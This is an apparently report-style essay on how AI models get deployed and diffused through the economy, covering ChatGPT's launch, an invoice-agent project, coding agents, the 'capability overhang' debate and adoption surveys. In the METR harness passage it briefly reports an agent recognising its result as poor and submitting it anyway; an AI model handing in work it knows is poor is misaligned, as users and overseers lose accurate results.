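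The people who built ChatGPT had not expected a hit. According to an account that Willison (2023) quotes, some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would try it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. Months later, OpenAI's Jan Leike still could not explain why it had spread so fast.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that he expected an outside developer to build something like ChatGPT and that the company kept encouraging people to try. But for a long time OpenAI's rules kept developers from building many kinds of chatbot, so some may have had the idea but not permission to build it. This makes Altman's account weaker evidence that outside developers lacked product sense.

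OpenAI changed the training, the interface and the price at the same time when it released ChatGPT. Nobody had offered InstructGPT free in a chat window, so there is no way to tell how much each change contributed to ChatGPT's popularity. The dialogue training is hard to classify as either a new capability or repackaging. It added no new method and barely raised benchmark scores, but following a vague request over several turns is an ability, even if the tests of 2022 did not measure it. The public largely overlooked a model with most of what ChatGPT needed for most of a year, but OpenAI had to do more than design a web interface to make it popular.

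### The steps of deployment

A company that wants a model to do a particular job has more to arrange than OpenAI did with its chatbot, because a chatbot's users choose their own tasks and judge the answers themselves. Teo describes a typical example in *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice*. For a master's project at MIT, Teo and a co-author built a system of agents for a global company that processes more than $75 billion in supplier invoices a year. The agents investigate invoices with errors, resolve the ones they can and pass the rest to a person.

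The first step is to choose a task narrow enough to test easily, such as detecting duplicate invoices, rather than a goal too broad to test, such as "improving accounts payable". The task also has to be worth automating. One of the company's regional divisions already processed 97% of its invoices without human help, while another processed only 67%, so most of the possible benefit was in the second.

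Next, the system needs information that pretraining could not have given it. To settle a disputed invoice, an agent needs the document, the original order, the supplier's earlier invoices, the company's rules and a way to record its decision. The quality of this material also matters. In one version of the invoice system, Teo tried to save money by using a cheaper model to read the documents. The agent that made the decisions then used about 68% more computation per invoice because it had to interpret badly extracted text.

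Written guidance can matter as much as data. *The Harness Effect* (Vaughan, 2026) relays another developer's comparison of programming agents on the same set of tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus scored 77% in the company's programming harness, Claude Code, with default settings. It scored 92.1% when the harness also gave it a file of advice on structuring the software.

The next step is to test the whole system on real past cases whose correct outcomes are known, including awkward ones. Testing the whole system matters because the cheap document reader looked like a saving until Teo measured its effect on the next stage. A public benchmark is a poor substitute because a general score can differ greatly from what a particular organisation will accept. METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that pass one such benchmark.

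Good tests also give an agent something to work towards. In March 2026 Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used an agent to speed up Liquid, a program for building web pages. Hundreds of people had already been improving Liquid for twenty years. The project had 974 automated tests to catch anything the agent broke and a script to measure speed. The agent ran some 120 experiments in about two days and made Liquid 53% faster on the benchmark. Willison thinks this would have been impossible without the existing tests, most of which must have been written without AI in mind.

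Even a well-tested system makes mistakes in use, so developers add checks. Some are ordinary software, such as a rule that the lines of an invoice must add up to its total. A second model can review the first one's work, and a person can review either. Human review is the most expensive, and a simple comparison shows when it pays:

p × r × L > h

A person should review a case when prL > h, where p is the chance that the system is wrong, r is the share of errors the reviewer catches, L is the cost of an error that gets through, and h is the cost of a review. If a review costs $3, an error costs $200, and reviewers catch three quarters of errors, a person should review any case with more than a 2% chance of being wrong. Estimating p for each case is the hard part, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

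Using a model can save time even when a person reviews all its output, if checking is much quicker than doing the work. Fleurique Franke, a Dutch family doctor, has ChatGPT draft replies to patients based on national guidelines, then checks and personalises each one. She estimates that this saves a third of her time, according to a January 2026 OpenAI report that promotes wider use of the company's products.

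Finally, the organisation has to change how it works. If clerks go on checking every invoice, the agents add a cost and save nothing. Some of the obstacles Teo found were outside the AI system: suppliers with several bank accounts, inconsistent tax treatment, and credit notes that the company's existing software could not handle.

### How errors accumulate

Checks matter most on long tasks, where small errors compound: 20 steps at 95% reliability succeed only about 36% of the time. If each of n steps has an independent chance e of going wrong, and a check after each one repairs a share c of the errors, then

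chance of success = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

If the check repairs half the errors, each step is effectively 97.5% reliable, and the chance of success rises by about two thirds, to about 60%, with the same model.

| Reliability per step | No check | Check repairs half the errors | Check repairs 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 60% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99% | 99.8% |

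In the formula, halving the model's error rate has the same effect on success as repairing half its errors afterwards, so a team that can't improve the model can get the same benefit by adding a check. The check helps less as the model improves. It adds 24 percentage points to the success rate when the model is 95% reliable, but only one when the model is 99.9% reliable.

Real checks also introduce errors, because a reviewer sometimes "corrects" a step that was right. Suppose the check that repairs half the errors also spoils 1% of the correct steps. In the 95% case, success then falls from 60% to about 50%. If it spoils more than about 2.6% of them, the system does worse than with no check. Errors are also rarely independent. A model reviewing its own work may miss the same thing twice, and one misread document can ruin every step that follows.

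### The invoice test and the failed pilots

Teo's project also tested how much the choice of model mattered by running four configurations on the same 44 test invoices. The premium configuration, with the strongest reasoning model and an expensive document reader, came last, resolving 40 invoices (91%) without human help. A budget configuration resolved 42, and a mid-priced one resolved all 44.

All the failures came in duplicate detection, where the agent had to weigh five competing rules at once. Teo thinks the strongest model reasoned too much, hedging over borderline matches that a simpler model flagged. The team also compared a fixed sequence of agents with a design in which a supervising agent checked the work and could send it back. The supervised version was slower and used more computation but resolved the same cases.

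Paying for the best model brought no visible benefit in this test, but the accuracy difference of four invoices is too small to establish that the strongest model was worse at this job. If the premium and mid-priced configurations were equally good and disagreed on four cases by chance, all four would favour the same one an eighth of the time. A clearer instruction about borderline matches might have removed the difference. Teo also notes that the test invoices had clearly defined errors. On ambiguous ones, stronger reasoning or a second attempt might have helped.

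Evidence about company projects more generally comes mostly from surveys. In August 2025, a claim that 95% of corporate AI pilots were failing helped to unsettle the stock market. The claim came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab, based on 52 interviews, a survey of 153 senior leaders and a review of 300 public AI projects. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) pointed out that investors took the report as a verdict on AI as a whole, although it was about how companies were using AI and why they might not be succeeding.

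Most of the companies in the 95% never ran a pilot, so the figure is not a failure rate for pilots. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host, went back to the report and found that 80% of the companies had never piloted a custom AI tool. Of the 20% that had, a quarter (5% of all the companies) succeeded by the researchers' standard within six months. The failure rate among companies that ran a pilot was therefore 75%.

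Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) objects that the chart behind the figure does not explain its sample sizes. If the percentages came from the 52 interviews, 5% would be two or three organisations. The same chart shows that 40% of companies had deployed general-purpose language models, which Futuriom considers a decent success. BigDATAwire notes that NANDA counted a pilot as a failure if it brought no sustained gain in profit, even if it had other benefits. In the newsletter AI Realist, Sukhareva calls the method sound but significantly limited, and points out that the report's emphasis on agents supports a technical standard that NANDA itself promotes.

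Other surveys from 2025 are less bleak, but they don't suggest that deployment was going smoothly. The consultancy ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that 31% of companies' priority uses of AI were in full production, double the share in its 2024 study, but only one initiative in four was achieving the expected return on growth. The 31% can't be compared directly with NANDA's 5%, because ISG counted uses and NANDA counted companies. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025) found that most organisations were still experimenting or running pilots.

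A pilot may fail because the model is too weak, the task is badly chosen, or the staff are unwilling to change their routine, and we can't tell which from the failure alone. NANDA's researchers blamed a poor fit between the tools and the work. They reported that projects with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools built in-house. Since both groups could generally buy the same models, the gap is some evidence that skill in deployment matters. But companies may also keep their most unusual problems in-house, which would produce the same gap.

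Gartner, a research firm, forecasts that companies will scrap more than 40% of AI agent projects by 2027 because of unclear business value, rising costs and inadequate risk controls. A better model would not necessarily fix any of these problems.

Repeating a disappointing project with a better model and changing nothing else would separate the causes. Programmers came close to this at the end of 2025.

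### Coding agents and the models of November 2025

Anthropic introduced Claude Code in February 2025. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) recalls that he did not use it daily for its first nine months, because he had to correct it too often to save much time. On November 24, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, the first model with which Claude Code generally got things right on the first attempt. OpenAI's Codex, a similar harness, became reliably useful to him with the GPT-5.1 models released that month.

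In a September talk, *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) describes how incremental improvements made tools that "often make mistakes" reliable enough for daily use. *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes via Simon Willison* (sahilds1, 2026) quotes him attributing this change to the reinforcement learning that OpenAI and Anthropic had spent most of 2025 on.

Other programmers described the same change. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that "coding agents basically didn’t work before December and basically work since", with some caveats. Paul Ford, who used to run a software firm, converted a large and awkward dataset for a friend and estimated that the job would once have cost $350,000. Chris Ashworth, whose company makes software for theatre lighting and sound, had spent two years dismissing every AI tool he tried. He then built a polished lighting application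 in a few days for an audience of three people.

These are personal impressions, and METR's early-2025 trial found that programmers can feel faster while working more slowly. But enthusiasm for AI does not explain the timing, because Willison had the same harness for nine months and seldom relied on it, and Ashworth had been a sceptic.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a LessWrong post, argues that much of the practical progress of 2025 came from the harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, and not from the models. Anthropic released a major update to Claude Code alongside Opus 4.5, so anyone who switched to the new model may also have got a better harness. The programmer Martin Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, credits the model and the harness together.

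METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares harnesses while keeping the model the same. METR usually runs models in one of two general-purpose harnesses, a plain ReAct loop or the more elaborate Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one agent suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and another group rates the proposals. Codex resembles ReAct but has a better tool for editing files. Claude Code can also start helper agents that search the code or plan the next steps. Both commercial harnesses have much longer instructions, including advice to keep a to-do list, and each company has tuned its harness to its own models.

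METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code over ReAct or for Codex over Triframe. To see how much luck affected the comparison, it resampled its results many times. Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, about what chance would give. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Raising Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its estimated time horizon.

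If the November update to Claude Code had been the main cause of the improvement, Opus 4.5 should have done better in Claude Code than in a plain loop. In a later comment on the LessWrong post, its author admitted missing METR's test and called the result really surprising.

However, METR's agents worked alone, while programmers usually watch a commercial harness and step in. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, though no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed its four-step plan, identified the result as poor and submitted it anyway. A person would probably have intervened at that point. The test does not measure the value of features that make supervision easier, and these may be most of what Claude Code's users pay for.

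A poor harness can also make a model score well below what it can achieve. Vaughan reports that Claude Opus scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark in a minimal harness and 78% in Claude Code. These figures are second-hand, and the minimal harness may have had a fault. They are still compatible with METR's result if a harness mainly has to provide what the task requires and refining it beyond that adds little.

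For programming, the evidence favours the model as the main cause of the change. In 2025 the product was available for nine months before a model arrived that could run it well. Willison says that many programmers then experimented over the December holidays and were ready to use the agents for real work by January. With ChatGPT, by contrast, a capable model was available for most of a year before anyone turned it into a popular product in 2022.

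### The capability overhang

A *capability overhang* is the gap between what existing models can do and what people and organisations use them for. For example, developers could rent ChatGPT's underlying model for almost a year before ChatGPT launched. In January 2026, OpenAI began to argue that a much larger gap had opened across the economy. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) calls tracking the gap a key priority for the world, and the company's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) tries to measure it.

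The measurement counts reasoning tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Harder questions generally lead the model to write more of it. Among users on the same plan, ChatGPT Plus, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. OpenAI's employees used 15 times as many as the typical subscriber. Across more than 70 countries, OpenAI found about three times as much use per person in leading countries as in lagging ones. It also reports that 19% of active users of its business plan had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used a reasoning model.

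These figures show that use varies widely, but not that people are missing something valuable. In almost any activity, the heaviest users do several times as much as the median user. If heavy users use seven times as many tokens overall and three times as many per message, they also send more than twice as many messages. Some of them probably have more work that suits a chatbot. OpenAI acknowledges that the comparison is an imperfect proxy because it does not measure the most the tools can do.

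Heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* makes a similar objection about productivity. OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time. Heise argues that this correlation can't support a claim about cause, let alone about national economies. Some of the 19% may have no data to analyse. People in a country with little ChatGPT use may also be using another company's models, and OpenAI cannot see that use.

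OpenAI has an obvious interest in the argument, since it earns money when people use its models more. Its proposed remedies include its own programmes for schools, health systems and governments. Osborne (2026) warns in *How countries can end the capability overhang* that countries using AI less than others risk falling behind in ways that will be hard to reverse. Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs the OpenAI division that sells to governments. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, Simo presents better ChatGPT products as the company's answer to the same problem. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, repeated the sevenfold figure after the Davos meeting that month. A few days earlier, according to Estrada (2026) in *There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing*, Friar had said that the only question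 about a stock market listing was when it would happen.

Microsoft's *Five ways we’re confusing AI capability and AI reality* summarises a talk that its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, gave on June 1, 2026. He said that today's models can do more than people use them for, but that better models would not by themselves bring fast deployment everywhere. An agent can build a prototype quickly because nothing constrains it, but a real product has to fit existing systems, rules and habits. Feedback is also slow in some fields. A model can already suggest particle physics experiments, but running one takes expensive equipment and expert labour. Scott said these problems "don’t go away just as a function of scaling up an AI model."

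Scott gave examples but no measurements. Microsoft also sells software and cloud services for this kind of integration, so it benefits if customers believe that the models are good enough and the remaining work is deployment. But Scott warned that progress will be slow and that much AI output may have no value, which is unlikely to help sales. He also said that much of what he now builds with coding agents had not been possible the previous November, so the overhang in programming was smaller then than it looks in hindsight.

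We can tell that some overhang exists without relying on either company's claims, because ChatGPT and the Shopify project both got new value from models that were already on sale. Its size across the economy is unknown. Measuring it would cost much more than counting tokens, because researchers would have to sample ordinary jobs, have skilled people deploy current models in them, and compare the results with what the same workplaces had achieved on their own.

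### Whether better models make this skill less necessary

Some deployment work exists only to compensate for a model's weaknesses. Developers split a job into small steps, word the instructions carefully, and add agents to supervise other agents. A better model needs less of this and may do better without it. METR built Triframe for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in the plain ReAct loop, though GPT-5 still did better in Triframe. The supervising agent in the invoice system brought no benefit.

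Newer models also build some of their own tools. When Willison asked Claude Fable 5 to fix a display fault in a web browser, it wrote its own program for taking screenshots and set up a small server to record what the browser was doing. In November 2026 he gave two of Anthropic's models access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located the source of a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimetres. He thinks the best current models can solve most problems by brute force if a person defines the goal and provides the necessary tools.

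People still have to supply the goal and the tools, which are a large part of deployment. A model's training data doesn't show whether a company would rather pay a suspicious invoice late or risk paying it twice. A model also can't give itself access to the supplier's records or accept legal responsibility for a payment. The division that handled only 67% of its invoices automatically faced mostly obstacles of this sort. Better models may help draft the rules and clean up the records, but somebody with authority has to approve them.

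Even the need for checks may not fall as fast as the table suggests, because people give better models longer tasks. At 99% reliability per step, a model completes a 20-step task 82% of the time, and many users would decide they no longer need a check. If they then give it a 100-step task, it succeeds 37% of the time, almost the same as the weaker model on 20 steps. Adding back a check that repairs half the errors raises this to about 60%. Demand for deployment skill would fall only if reliability improved faster than tasks grew longer.

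How quickly a better model leads to a better product also depends on the type of work. In programming, existing tests check much of the model's output, and a developer can undo most mistakes in seconds, so the product improves almost at once. An invoice system has fewer ready-made tests, and a payment sent to the wrong account is hard to recover. A new model may be just as large an improvement there, but the company can't safely rely on it before testing it on its own cases.

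Those test cases are likely to stay useful longer than most of the harness. When a new model comes out, a company with several hundred past invoices and their correct outcomes can switch off one check or instruction at a time and see whether the results get worse. Without those cases, it may keep paying for a supervising agent that no longer helps.

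## How fast AI is spreading, compared with earlier technologies

How much AI changes a whole economy depends on how many organisations test it on their own work, as a company might test a new model on its past invoices, and on how long they take. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through an economy, including the changes in work that make it useful. Electricity took about forty years to diffuse through factories. Whether AI will take as long depends only partly on how good the models become.

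### Invention, innovation and diffusion

The best-known argument for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They consider AI a "normal" technology like electricity and the internet, meaning a tool whose effects depend on what people and institutions do with it. They expect the large effects to take decades.

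They separate three processes. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns the methods into products, and *diffusion* brings the products into general use. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law in which a new language model is an invention, a research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms widely adopt the tool. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption by individuals and the later adaptation of organisations, business models and laws.

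A laboratory can finish a new model in months, but the later stages take longer because users have to learn what a product is good for and organisations have to change their routines. Testing adds more delay where mistakes hurt people. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, cites a hospital tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own validation, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Slow adoption can also slow invention when a system has to learn from real use. The chess program AlphaZero surpassed every human after only three hours of play against itself, while self-driving cars have had to learn from real roads for about twenty years.

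In July 2026 Narayanan restated the argument in a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, *What will be left for us to work on?* He said that existing models already have the economic potential, and that the barriers to using it will come down over a couple of decades even if the models stop improving. They include unreliability, the difficulty of connecting models to existing systems, professional knowledge that nobody has written down, and regulation. He argued that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work, not even an AI that builds its own successor. A new drug would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

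Reliability doesn't fit well in that list, because laboratories can improve it. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Even an accurate agent is of limited use to a company that can't predict which tasks it will fail, but a better model can remove this barrier. Many programmers began to rely on coding agents only with the models of November 2025, which were dependable enough. The claim that capability no longer limits adoption is therefore too strong for at least one occupation.

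Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the latest version of the thesis in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation in November. Rishi Bommasani was the first author of the 2021 survey that named foundation models. The three consider advanced AI transformative, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than progress in capabilities does. They also criticise people who identify a bottleneck without asking how to ease it. If drug trials delay new medicines, for example, the next question is whether regulators could make testing faster. The forecast of decades therefore depends partly on choices, and better institutions could shorten that time.

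### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

Narayanan's main historical example is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David made famous in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Companies had been buying computers for decades, yet productivity growth had been disappointing, and David pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about electricity.

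Thomas Edison opened central power stations in London and New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share didn't pass half until around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s.

Factory design caused much of the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand within reach of the shafts, which is also why factories had several floors and heavy frames. Running even one machine meant turning all the shafts. When owners first bought electric motors, many kept the shafts and belts and replaced the steam engine with a single motor or with one for each group of machines. This saved some fuel but changed little else.

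The larger gains came when engineers put a small motor on every machine. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, and a breakdown in one place no longer stopped everything. Builders could put up lightly built, single-storey factories with room overhead for cranes and better lighting. But this required new buildings and layouts, and architects and engineers who knew how to design them. Owners of old factories that still made money had little reason to hurry. The change came fastest in growing industries that were building new plants anyway, and cheaper electricity helped in the 1910s. In David's statistical estimate, the growth in electric motors accounted for roughly half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

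The forty years may not apply directly to AI. An office can change its procedures without abandoning a building, which should make the change faster. But a bad procedure can last indefinitely, whereas a building eventually wears out and its owner has to decide what to do. The starting date for AI is also unclear. If we count from ChatGPT's release, late 2026 corresponds to about 1886 in the timeline for electricity.

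In a 2021 paper, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained why the early years of such a technology can look even worse than they are, and called the pattern the *productivity J-curve*. Suppose a firm of 100 people makes 100 units a year, and five of them then spend a year redesigning its work around a new tool. Output falls to 95 with the same staff, so measured productivity drops by 5%. The five have produced a better way of working, which is valuable, but official statistics don't count it as output. A few years later, everyone is back on ordinary work and the new methods let them make 110 units. Measured productivity has risen by 16% from its low point, but this overstates the progress because the statistics never counted the new methods as an input.

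In general, the error in measured growth is roughly

true growth − measured growth ≈ (I/Y) × g_I − s_K × g_K

where I/Y is the value of this hidden investment relative to output, g_I is how fast the investment is growing, s_K is the share of income that the accumulated hidden assets earn, and g_K is how fast those assets are growing. At the start the investment grows quickly and there are few assets, so the first term is larger and measured growth is too low. Later the investment levels off while the assets are still growing, and measured growth is too high. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that, with the hidden assets connected to computer hardware and software included, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level.

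An early lack of productivity gains doesn't prove there is a J-curve, because a technology that doesn't work would produce no gains either. Low productivity may be the bottom of the J if firms are spending heavily to retrain staff and rebuild their processes. But firms that have only bought some subscriptions have made little hidden investment that could raise productivity later.

### Who uses generative AI, and how much

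Individuals have adopted generative AI quickly. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) surveyed a representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 and found that 45% used it by late 2024. Measured from each technology's first mass-market product, people had adopted generative AI at work as fast as they had adopted the personal computer, and overall faster than either the computer or the internet. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, based on the same survey, put the share of users at 54.6%. Counting only use outside work, the share was 54.8% by the second quarter of 2026, up from 45.9% a year earlier, according to the series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*.

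Most people who use generative AI at work don't use it every day. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that 40.7% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. Both figures had risen by nearly a third in a year, so daily users remained about 29% of all users, and the typical user doesn't seem to have become much more dependent on it. Poleg, whose tracker follows the same survey, puts weekly use at work at nearly four in ten employed adults in the second quarter of 2026.

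Most private use is also light. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) summarises a June 2025 Census Bureau survey in which 35% of adults said someone in their household had used AI to find information in the previous two months. Only 4.5% reported using it instead of hiring a person.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that enthusiasts confuse access with use. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they criticise a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Facebook or Netflix. Social networks start slowly because they are of little use until people's friends join, and Netflix charged a subscription. Two months is also too short for anyone to have changed how they work. These criticisms are fair, but Narayanan and Kapoor also say that growth then slowed sharply, with ChatGPT apparently reaching only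 200 million users a year later. Growth has since sped up again, and OpenAI's Sam Altman put the number at 800 million a week in October 2025.

Official figures for firms are much lower. Every two weeks, the U.S. Census Bureau asks a large, representative sample of American businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% said yes from December 2025 to early May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to be using AI within six months. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the bureau's data, puts the share at 24.6% by early October, slightly above what firms had expected.

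Large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the bureau's six latest surveys and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. Firms with one to four employees were slightly ahead of the next two size groups, at 23.3%. A year earlier, a chart of the same survey had seemed to show large companies giving up AI. The bureau has since broadened its question, so the old and new figures can't be joined into one series, but the new figures have risen steadily.

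### Why the surveys disagree

Other sources give figures several times as high. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms actively used AI. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) reports that more than half of the businesses using Ramp, a platform for managing company spending, paid for an AI product in September 2026. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Ramp figure with the Census figure and with a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use at their organisations.

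| Source | Date | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Sept.–Oct. 2026 | US firms that used AI in the last two weeks | 24.6% |
| Bick and colleagues | Nov. 2025 | US workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
| Ramp | Sept. 2026 | Ramp's US business customers that paid for AI that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Published Feb. 2026 | Firms in four countries whose executives report active use | 69% |
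| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Nov. 2025 | Share of US workers whose employer uses AI | 78% |
| McKinsey | May–June 2026 | Respondents in 97 countries whose organisation uses AI regularly | Nearly 90% |

Counting firms gives a very different adoption rate from counting workers. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ over half the workforce. The Census figure therefore mostly describes small businesses. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which polls executives, weights each firm by its employment. Allen thinks that differences in what surveys count and which firms respond probably explain most of the disagreement between their results.

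*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting the same answers by employment raises the figure to 32%. The Atlanta survey's employment-weighted figure from the same winter was 78%. Weighting therefore accounts for about 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%, and the other 46 need a different explanation.

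Allen suggests several possible reasons why the Census survey and surveys of executives give different results. The Census survey used to ask only about AI in producing goods or services, and its respondents may still think that minor uses don't count. About one in ten answer that they don't know. Executives may have a better view of the whole firm, but they are also under pressure to say that they are using AI. Confusion about minor uses may matter most, because somebody in a company of 5,000 people is almost certainly using a chatbot, and whether that counts as the company using AI depends on how the person filling in the form interprets the question.

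The Census series is the best measure of how many businesses have adopted AI, and the worker survey is the best measure of how many people use it in their jobs. The 78% is closer to an upper limit on how many workers could have access through their employers. Hours of use matter more than any of these figures for the argument about diffusion.

### Revenue, productivity and jobs

Revenue shows what customers will pay for, which surveys of use don't. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, up from $6 billion a year earlier. Few companies have ever grown so fast, but even if every customer were American, that would be less than a thousandth of American output, which is about $30 trillion a year. Revenue can also grow without AI spreading widely. Allen suggests that heavy use in a few fields such as software engineering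 might be enough to justify the investment in AI, even if most other occupations hardly change.

The most direct evidence on productivity comes from workers' own estimates of the time they save. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate that generative AI saved 2.16% of all work hours in the first quarter of 2026, up from 1.62% a year earlier. That averages about 52 minutes per 40-hour week across all workers, including those who never use it. If workers had turned all the additional savings into output, productivity growth would have been about half a percentage point higher that year. American productivity grew by roughly 1.5% a year before the pandemic, so this would be a substantial contribution, though hard to distinguish from the usual fluctuations.

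The true effect is probably smaller. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged their own savings, and people who do save an hour may spend it on something other than extra work. Saved time may also fail to raise output if a later step is the bottleneck, as happens when developers write more code than anyone can review.

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, and nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. More than two thirds used AI themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%.

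Narayanan's description, that adaptation has not really started, fits these answers better than a J-curve does, though they are sometimes taken as evidence of one. In a J-curve, firms go through a costly reorganisation whose benefits come later. Firms averaging 1.5 hours a week look more like the factory owner who has bought one motor. That average covers thousands of firms and hides some that have changed far more, such as the software company that doubled its pull requests.

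The evidence on jobs is similar. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted summary of the Census working paper, puts the share of firms reporting AI-related job cuts at 2%, while two thirds of adopters used AI mainly to assist with tasks. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a large survey of chatbot use to official records in 2025 and found no noticeable effect on pay or hours. Narayanan notes that there are more radiologists now than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would soon replace them, and that the number of translators has stayed roughly stable even though machine translation came close to human quality years ago.

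Averages can hide losses in one group. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined American payroll records in 2025 and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Other changes after 2022, such as higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring, may explain part of this, although the researchers tried to account for such shocks. If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing anyone, a question about job cuts would miss the decline.

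### Whether AI can skip the slow part

The simplest reason to expect AI to spread faster than earlier technologies is that people can use it on devices they already own. Factories needed power stations, cables and motors to use electricity, while a new AI model reaches hundreds of millions of people on the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but argue that "deployment is not diffusion". They note that almost a year after reasoning models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. But their example also shows that such a gap can close quickly. Use of reasoning rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, without users having to learn anything.

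AI adoption feels so fast partly because people have had no gradual introduction to it. In the 1990s, they had years to get used to the internet while computers became cheaper and more websites appeared. With AI, people who hear of a new use have to decide at once whether to try it, and most of the time they decide not to.

Chatbots remove another obstacle by accepting plain language. Early computer users had to learn commands, but a worker who can describe a task to a colleague can describe it to a chatbot. This probably explains much of the rapid private adoption. At work, though, people also have to learn which tasks to hand over and how to check the results. That is harder than typing a request, and a chatbot that answers everything fluently doesn't make it easier. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), which draws on the survey by Bick and colleagues, finds that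 what AI can do in a job does not definitively predict whether workers adopt it.

A more serious difference is that AI can help with its own deployment, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that AI will adapt itself to the job, while earlier technologies required people to adapt the job to the machine. Coding agents already write software that connects models to a company's records, and better agents could document procedures or draft new ones. This could remove much of the technical delay, but it does less to reduce delays caused by people with authority, such as regulators, insurers and managers who disagree about who should approve a payment. As with software releases, the part of the process that AI can't speed up limits the overall pace, and nobody has measured how large that part is.

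New firms could bypass the managers. *Lab vs. Life* compares them to Uber, which did not wait for taxi companies to change. Electrification supports this argument, since growing industries with new plants adopted motors first. There are some signs that this is happening now with AI. Allen cites research that found a jump in new AI-related businesses in 2023, and other studies that found younger firms used AI more actively.

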